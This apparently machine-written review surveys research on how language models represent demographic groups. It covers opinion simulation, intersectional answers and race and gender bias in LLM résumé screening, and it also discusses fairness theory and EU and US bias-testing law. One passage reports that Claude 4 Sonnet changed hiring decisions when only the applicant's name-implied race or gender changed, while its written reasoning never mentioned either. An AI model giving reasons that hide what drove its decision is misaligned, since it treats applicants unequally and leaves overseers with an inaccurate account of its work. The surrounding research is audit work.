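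Robbani then used activation patching to look for layers where identity affected the answer. Each patch replaced the output of all 32 heads in a layer at the token that named the group. After correction for the number of tests, the only reliable effect was in layer 11 for race and ideology, one of the types with a weaker arrangement. No layer had a reliable effect for education and income, which had one of the best arrangements. Patching only the layer 11 head that had done well across types gave worse predictions for race and religion than patching a random head did, in all 12 pairs of groups.

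Robbani concludes that a model can arrange groups faithfully without using the arrangement. The evidence separates faithful arrangement from use, but it doesn't show that the arrangement was available when the model answered. The scores in the table come from prompts that contained no opinion question. When a question followed, the scores at the layer 11 head fell from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income and from 0.59 to 0.17 for race and party. Only the score for race and religion rose, from 0.33 to 0.49. Robbani replies that the new scores don't predict use either, but six types of group are too few to settle this. Patching one layer at a time can also miss information that several layers carry.

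### Probes that predict a group's answers

Jahanparast, Hong and Chang had earlier reached a more optimistic conclusion in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*. They trained probes to predict how 22 demographic groups answer survey questions, and the predictions were 52% to 66% closer to people's answers than the models' own outputs were. They traced the gap to the unembedding, the final step that turns activations into probabilities for words, so the activations held information about the groups' opinions that the outputs didn't express. They also found features in attention heads that respond to particular groups, and changing those features moved the models' answers towards or away from a group's.

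Robbani's probe on the layer 11 head also did better than the model, coming 21% to 31% closer to the survey. But Robbani got even closer by simply averaging the other groups' real answers to each question, regardless of which group was being asked about. For age and party, the error was 0.300 for the model, 0.211 for the best probe, and 0.133 for this average.

A probe can have a lower average error than the model and still miss how groups differ. Suppose 60% of group A, 50% of group B and 40% of group C agree with a statement. The model predicts 20% for all three, and a probe predicts 50% for all three. The probe's average error is about 7 percentage points, against the model's 30, but its predictions don't show that A agrees more than C. Robbani used rank correlation to test whether predictions put the groups in the right order on single questions. The probes scored between −0.05 and 0.07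 and the model's own answers between 0.06 and 0.11, while the highest score possible given survey noise was about 0.81 to 0.86.

This can be true even if some groups are arranged well. A distance averaged over hundreds of questions can show that Democrats and Republicans are far apart, but not which of them is more likely to support a particular policy.

The same comparison raises a doubt about the improvement of 52% to 66%, since a probe could achieve much of it by learning how Americans in general answer. However, Robbani held out one group at a time, so the probe had already seen how other groups answered the same questions. Jahanparast and colleagues used a harder test, with new questions, according to PaperNotes' *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a machine-written summary. Their success in changing the answers is also better evidence about groups than the accuracy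 of the probes.

### Identities that converge in the upper layers

In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) locate the problem before the final step. They simulated 500 people and plotted the activations at the last token of each prompt. The points spread out towards the middle layers, then contracted into dense clusters in the upper ones. They call this diversity collapse and suggest that an identity in the prompt loses influence as the layers process it.

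The plots alone can't establish this. Near the end of the network, the last token's activations have to favour one of a few answer options, so they might form clusters even if the model had used every identity correctly. Groups can also be close together and still easy to separate, as airplanes and dogs were in the classifiers trained on merged labels.

As a remedy, Wang, Zhou and colleagues add the identity directly to the activations. For each value of a feature, such as low income, GPT-4o wrote role descriptions and 40 survey questions about the feature. They averaged the model's activations while it answered in those roles, then subtracted the average over all values of the feature. When the model simulates a person with that value, they change its activations h to

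h′ = h + d + ε,

where d is the resulting vector and ε is random noise that stands for differences between individuals. They add some features in lower layers and others in higher ones. They also translate each prompt into one of five languages chosen at random and add a vector trained on text in that language.

They tested the method on 259 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B measure how far the simulated answers were from the real ones, with 0 for a perfect match:

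| Method | Difference from real answers |
|---|---|
| Question only | 1.39 |
| Written profile in the prompt | 1.22 |
| Full method | 0.48 |
| Full method without the written profile | 0.50 |
| Full method without noise | 0.72 |
| Full method without identity vectors | 0.97 |

The method also had the best overall score in three other models, the largest with 24 billion weights. The identity vectors contributed most to the improvement, but a good part of it came from random noise. The score compares all 100 simulated people with the real sample, so it would not change if the simulated atheists and Catholics exchanged answers. A better score therefore means that the sample as a whole became more realistic, but not that each group received its own opinions. The vectors also come from a model playing roles that another model wrote, so they may repeat the misportrayal found in GPT-4. The researchers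 removed only role descriptions that were explicitly stereotyped, offensive or irrelevant.

Training a model to play roles doesn't reliably make simulated people more varied. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 profiles with 26 attributes each and had them fill in a personality questionnaire. With Llama 3.1 8B, 47% of real respondents had a simulated respondent with similar results, compared with 16% for a version trained further on literary characters. Adding profiles barely raised that share. In a separate test of moral judgments, the political ideology in the profile explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers.

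### Groups defined by several features

Simulated respondents would be most useful for intersectional groups, which combine features such as race and party. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether models use all the features they receive. They first checked how real opinions combine. If 50% of Americans agree with a statement, along with 60% of group A and 45% of group B, adding each group's difference from the national figure predicts 50 + 10 − 5 = 55% agreement among people who belong to both. Real groups in the Pew data followed this rule closely.

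For each combined group, the study compared the fit of the two features' sum with that of the better-fitting single feature. For real groups, the sum would fit better only 49.3% of the time even if addition were exactly right, because of sampling noise and because it is compared with the better of two single features. It fitted better 44.4% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum fitted better 9.3% of the time, compared with 29.7% if addition were exactly right.

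Another test used the models' errors to trace which features had affected the answer. Suppose a model overstates worry about crime when the prompt gives a person's race, and overstates trust in the police when it gives the person's party. If the model uses both features when the prompt gives both, its answers should contain both errors. In all eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the errors from a single feature explained the combined group's errors better than the sum of both did in 75% to 82% of cases. Because of noise, this figure would be about 40% for a model that added the features perfectly and 84% for one that used a single feature. With three features, the sum of all three was the best explanation in only 8% to 10% of cases.

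The models often kept a feature other than the one that mattered most to real opinions. Judged against the survey, they kept race 9.5 percentage points too rarely, religion 5 points too rarely and gender 12.5 points too often. GPT-4o-mini dropped Black, Hispanic, Asian, atheist and Jewish identities, among others, too often, and kept "White" too often. Llama 3.1 8B already kept race too rarely before post-training, which hardly changed this. The problem therefore has a different origin from Llama 3's loss of the racial sense of "black" and "white", which Sun and colleagues attributed to post-training.

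A more detailed profile may not help a researcher. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), which tested every combination of attributes on five tasks that require subjective judgments, reports that adding attributes can reduce agreement with people. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's data, accuracy didn't improve with more features once they allowed for the greater noise in surveys of small groups.

The models' answers for single features are already inaccurate, so fixing how they combine features would not be enough. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos added GPT-4o-mini's own single-feature answers, the error for pairs was 0.247, slightly worse than the 0.238 from asking the model about the pair directly. When they added the real survey answers for each feature, the error fell to 0.062. A researcher who has survey results for Black Americans and for Republicans can therefore estimate the opinions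 of Black Republicans much better by adding those results than by asking this model.

### Where the explanations conflict

Wang, Zhou and colleagues think the upper layers weaken the differences between identities, while Jahanparast and colleagues think the information survives until the final step. Robbani's scores fit the second view better. Averaged over all heads, the score for age and party was 0.47 in the second quarter of the network and still 0.42 in the last. The score for race and religion rose with each quarter, from 0.09 in the first to 0.17 in the last.

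Both accounts could still be partly right. A rank correlation doesn't change when all distances shrink together, and a probe can give a small difference a large weight. The upper layers could keep the groups in the right order while bringing them so close together that the final step hardly responds to the differences. To test this, researchers could enlarge the differences in the upper layers, without adding new information about the groups, and check whether each group's answers improve.

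Studies conflict more sharply over whether models respond too little to identity. In Robbani's experiments, the predictions barely moved, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that GPT-4o-mini exaggerated most single features. Naming a party changed 13% of its answers on average, compared with a real difference of 7%. For race, the simulated and real differences were both 8%. The studies used different models, and Robbani read the probabilities of answer letters while Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked for counts of people. Robbani measured only movement towards the group's real answers, so a large change in the wrong direction would not have counted as a response.

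The accounts of what happens inside the network come from studies of small models. Robbani examined models with 7 and 8 billion weights and ran the patching only on Mistral-7B. According to PaperNotes, Jahanparast and colleagues used models in the same range, and the largest model that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested had 24 billion weights. The finding about combined features extends to much stronger models, although GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered only two of the 15 surveys. GPT-5.5's error was more than a third lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, yet it relied on a single feature just as often. That result concerns only the models' answers, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos leave open whether the models fail to represent the dropped feature or represent it but give it too little weight.

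## Race and gender in models that screen job applicants

An employer who screens job applicants usually wants the same résumé to get the same answer whether the applicant is Black or white, a man or a woman, whereas researchers who simulate survey respondents want a model's answers to change with the group. Economists test human employers by sending out pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the name, and the same test works on language models. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent such applications to 108 large American companies, which called back applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

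### Company details that bring out a gap

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on 111 real résumés from information technology to suggest a different race or gender, then asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the racial gap in interview rates was at most about two percentage points in the four open models tested.

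The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason in writing before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points.

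When gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The cause remains unclear. Phrases on Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds might have encouraged these gaps, but a version without the phrases produced gaps of similar size.

Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the race or gender associated with the name changed, but neither race nor gender appeared in its written reasoning.

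### Neutralizing race and gender in the activations

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the open models' activations while they screened applicants. The method, called affine concept editing, has four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people from two groups, and average its activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u for race or gender.
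3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. During screening, move every activation vector v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If the two averages lie at 1 and 3 along u, then b is 2. Applicants at 0.9 and 2.6 both move to 2. A simpler edit would move everyone to 0, but in this example neither group is near 0. In early trials, that simpler edit left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

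Unlike LEACE, the edit does not guarantee linear guardedness on the data used to fit it. Because of the division in step 2, u usually doesn't run exactly along the line between the two averages, so some of the difference between them remains. But employers care about the effect on decisions, and the edit reduced those gaps to typically less than one percentage point and always less than 2.5.

The edit also worked on a cue that was absent from the invented scenarios. The researchers replaced names with membership of a college alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, where most students are not Black. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this preference. The colleges also differ in prestige, but if prestige fully explained the preference, an edit built from race in unrelated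 scenarios would probably not have worked.

The cost to other abilities depended on the model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the scores were:

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the share of applicants they accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points. But MMLU is a poor measure of whether a model still picks good employees, and most of the prompts had no detailed job description to judge applicants against. The edit also addresses only bias between Black and white applicants and between men and women. It requires access to the model's activations, so an employer who rents a commercial model can't use it.

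### A gap that changed sign

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. For each posting they created four pairs of applicants who were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. The model answered yes or no to a phone interview. Some of the results were:

| Model | Released | Callback rate, white minus Black (points) |
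|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16, not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14, not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names slightly more than human employers had. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, and seven of those results hold after correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

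Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. They tested no base models, and their claim about the 2023 generation of models is based only on GPT-3.5-turbo. But the explanation fits the earlier finding that post-training moved models' internal scores in favour of Black applicants.

An average gap can also hide much of what a name does. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so its gap is

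(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the name changed the decision in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of these changes cancel out, so the average gap is only 3 points. Some probably reflect particular names rather than race, but an applicant can still miss an interview because of a name. An edit that brings the average gap close to zero could leave many of these reversals in place.

The direction of bias also varies by setting. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate how well a job suited candidates whose profiles explicitly stated their gender or race. Postings full of words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the ratings of women, and postings that asked for "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style" lowered the ratings of candidates who weren't white. An audit with one neutral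 posting would have missed this. Employers also can't count on staff to correct a biased model. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment with 528 people in which participants followed a biased model's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Proxies in a résumé without a name

Many employers remove names and nationalities before screening. Tan and colleagues found that models could still infer ethnicity, mostly from the languages an applicant listed. An employer could delete that line too, so Chen and Xiao (2026) tested in *Beyond the Name* whether this would be enough. They wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The résumés all listed English as the only language and differed only in a closing section on community work, activities and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background.

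Nine models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average, even though they could answer that they couldn't tell. They were always right when the cues were explicit. With the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models, so a test with only obvious cues would hide the differences between them. Software can easily delete a nationality or language field, but it can't delete every sentence that might reveal a background without also deleting evidence of what the applicant has done.

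Information about race and gender had no detectable effect on screening. The differences in suitability scores that appeared in all the models were below 0.13 points out of 100. But every résumé met all the mandatory requirements, and most models shortlisted every applicant, so the test had little chance of detecting discrimination.

Chen and Xiao also found that an audit can create a gap. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a sign of discrimination. When the models had to choose between two résumés, one comparison with Anglo applicants gave a ratio of 0.39, which looks like a severe violation. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. When forced to choose, they mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and they also tended to prefer résumés with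 the extra section.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested whether a user's group affects how much expertise a model represents the user as having. They found a direction for expertise by taking the difference between the model's activations for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and those for sentences by beginners. They then had users ask work-related questions and state a gender, race or income, and measured how far along this direction the activations lay.

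In three small models, the position shifted with details that have no bearing on competence. Gemma-2-2B placed white and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high positions to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, so the pattern did not simply match familiar stereotypes. The evidence on race and gender is less clear than the paper's summary suggests, because the caption to its main results reports no significant differences for either.

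In a hiring task based on that of Karvonen and Marks, Fuentes and Mueller found no significant difference in hiring rates between groups. Their prompts gave only the role and the résumé, and Karvonen and Marks had found that gaps often don't appear in such simple settings. Pushing the activations towards "beginner" lowered Gemma-2-9B's hiring rate from 78.4% to 52.7%, and Llama 3 8B's from 95.3% to 41.2%. The representation of expertise can influence a decision, but the experiment doesn't show that the shifts caused by race or gender are large enough to do so. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so that model probably relied mainly on something else.

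### Why an auditor still needs the labels

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the model shortlists 60 of the men and 18 of the women. The rates are 30% and 18%, a ratio of 0.6, which is well below four fifths. An auditor without gender labels sees only that the model shortlisted 78 of 300 people, or 26%, and has no reason to investigate.

Selection rates by race and gender reflect every proxy in the real applications. Swapping names on test résumés can't replace comparing these rates, because it misses proxies such as career breaks.

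An employer can keep race and gender out of the screening decision and still use them in the audit. Applicants can state them on a separate form that the screening model never receives, and the auditor can later match the forms to the model's decisions. Developers also need labels to edit a model, because the directions that Karvonen and Marks neutralized came from examples labelled by race and gender.

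### Should a model tell groups apart?

Gao and colleagues regard the older preference for white applicants and the newer preference for Black ones as equally wrong, because both violate equal treatment. On this view, an individual applicant shouldn't lose an interview to correct an average. Racial categories are also coarse, and a preference that helps a disadvantaged group today can help a powerful one after a change of management. The standard is also practical, because anyone can check it by changing the applicant's group and seeing whether the model's answer changes. The Trump administration also appeals to equal treatment in arguing for a colour-blind census.

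Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) object in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that this check counts every difference as a fault. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups identically. They built eight new benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions.

Four of the benchmarks concern facts, such as which religious group could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country, or when American law permits different treatment. One question is which headgear a clothing store that bans all head coverings may forbid an applicant to wear. The store may forbid a baseball cap but not a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four benchmarks concern values, such as whether it is more harmful to assume that a Muslim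 is a terrorist than to assume it of an atheist.

Two scores summarize the results. Let A be the number of correct answers to questions that call for a distinction, and F the number of times the model makes a distinction where it shouldn't. With 1,000 questions of each kind,

difference awareness = A ÷ 1,000

contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + F).

A model with A = 600 and F = 300 would score 0.60 and 0.67. Guessing gives one third on both, and a model that never distinguishes between groups has a difference awareness of 0.

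The study tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. One model correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it answered that neither men nor women were. Instructions to pay more attention to differences made the models distinguish between groups more often, including where they shouldn't. Sun and colleagues reduced stereotypes by making Llama 3 represent race, which also suggests that ignoring group membership isn't always safer.

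Much of this is compatible with equal treatment. A model that correctly describes the law on hijabs can apply the same law to everyone, and one that correctly identifies an occupation as dominated by women doesn't have to favour anyone in it. Some of the questions about values do conflict with equal treatment. In one benchmark, the correct answer is that employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, which many supporters of equal treatment would mark as wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept that such answers depend on values, and advise users to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

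Career breaks show how the two views differ in hiring. If 10 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally skilled women have taken a long break, a model that rejects anyone with a break accepts 90 men and 70 women, so the women's acceptance rate is 0.78 times the men's. Someone who defines fairness as equal treatment would accept this because the same rule applies to everyone, unless the employer chose the rule to keep women out. Someone who thinks fairness requires attention to groups would ask whether people with breaks do the job any worse. If they don't, this person would want the employer to drop the rule, which would also help the 10 men. Dropping the rule uses gender only to find the problem, while adding points to women's scores would use it in the decision itself, which supporters of equal treatment object to most strongly.

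Medicine can make it harder to keep the group out of the decision. Wang, Phan and colleagues cite research by Zink and colleagues (2024), who found that models without race can be worse at correcting racial disparities. An invented example shows how. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have a family history of a cancer, which gives them a 20% risk of developing it, while the others have a 4% risk. A hospital's records contain all of these histories for white patients but only half for Black patients. Among 100 patients of each race, 80 white and 90 Black patients then have no recorded history. The white patients' risk is 4%, while the Black patients' is

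(80 × 4% + 10 × 20%) ÷ 90 ≈ 5.8%.

A model that doesn't use race gives all 170 patients the same risk, about 4.9%. If the hospital offers screening to patients with a risk of 5% or higher, it would screen none of them using this model, but would offer screening to the 90 Black patients using a model that includes race.

A defender of equal treatment can reply that race is only a proxy for incomplete records. Some Black patients with complete records don't need the test, while some white patients with incomplete records do, so the hospital should ask everyone about their family again. This remedy is better if the hospital can carry it out, but until it does, the race-blind model misses people at higher risk. The hospital would also need to compare the groups to discover that its records were worse for one of them.

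### Sensitive data for bias testing in the European Union

European data protection law generally forbids organizations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender is not among them, so a European employer can compare men and women more easily than ethnic groups. The EU's AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk systems, including those used for recruitment, process such data to detect and correct bias. This exception didn't cover employers who used a system bought from someone else.

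The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026 and extends the exception to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. According to the regulation's preamble, bias can arise from how an organization uses a system, and detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest.

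The permission is narrow. The same conditions apply as before, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them. The organization must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough;
- limit reuse of the data and protect people's identities;
- control and document who has access;
- keep the data from other parties;
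- delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
- record why it needed the data.

When the EU's data protection authorities reviewed the proposal in January, they asked for strict necessity and a clearly limited scope, according to the National Law Review.

These conditions protect applicants but make auditing harder. An employer may struggle to give an outside auditor the labels. Once the employer deletes them after one correction, it has nothing to test the next version of the model with, even though later training can bring a gap back. The article also doesn't require applicants to state their ethnicity, so an employer who has never asked still has no labels.

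*Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the same amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to December 2027. Providers of recruitment systems can therefore already use sensitive data to look for bias, but the Act doesn't yet require them to look for it.

### Disparate impact in the United States

American law distinguishes between treating people differently because of their group and using a neutral rule that excludes one group more than another. Lawyers call the second disparate impact, and the career-break rule is an example. Under the Civil Rights Act, applicants can challenge such a rule by showing that a specific practice caused a large statistical gap. The employer must then show that the practice serves a business need, and the applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

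In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases under this doctrine low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, were unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office objected that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. The office would limit the doctrine to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that ordinary selection procedures are related to the job. A woman rejected for a career break would then probably lose her case unless she could show that the rule was arbitrary.

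By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts, and only Congress can repeal the Act. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, stresses in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act's disparate-impact provisions still apply to automated screening, and argues that they set the right test for any screening tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

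Private lawsuits can also continue. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to most of the largest American companies, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

Evidence for such cases may become harder to find. For 60 years, tens of thousands of companies had to report the demographic make-up of their workforces to the EEOC. In July the commission voted to propose ending the requirement. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged the public to defend the reports because discrimination is easy to deny when nobody measures it. On 8 December the commission voted to drop the requirement (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*,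 2026). Investigators could use the reports to identify companies that employed far fewer women or Black workers than similar companies, which gave them a reason to ask for hiring records. The reports couldn't show whom a screening model rejected, because they counted employees, not applicants.
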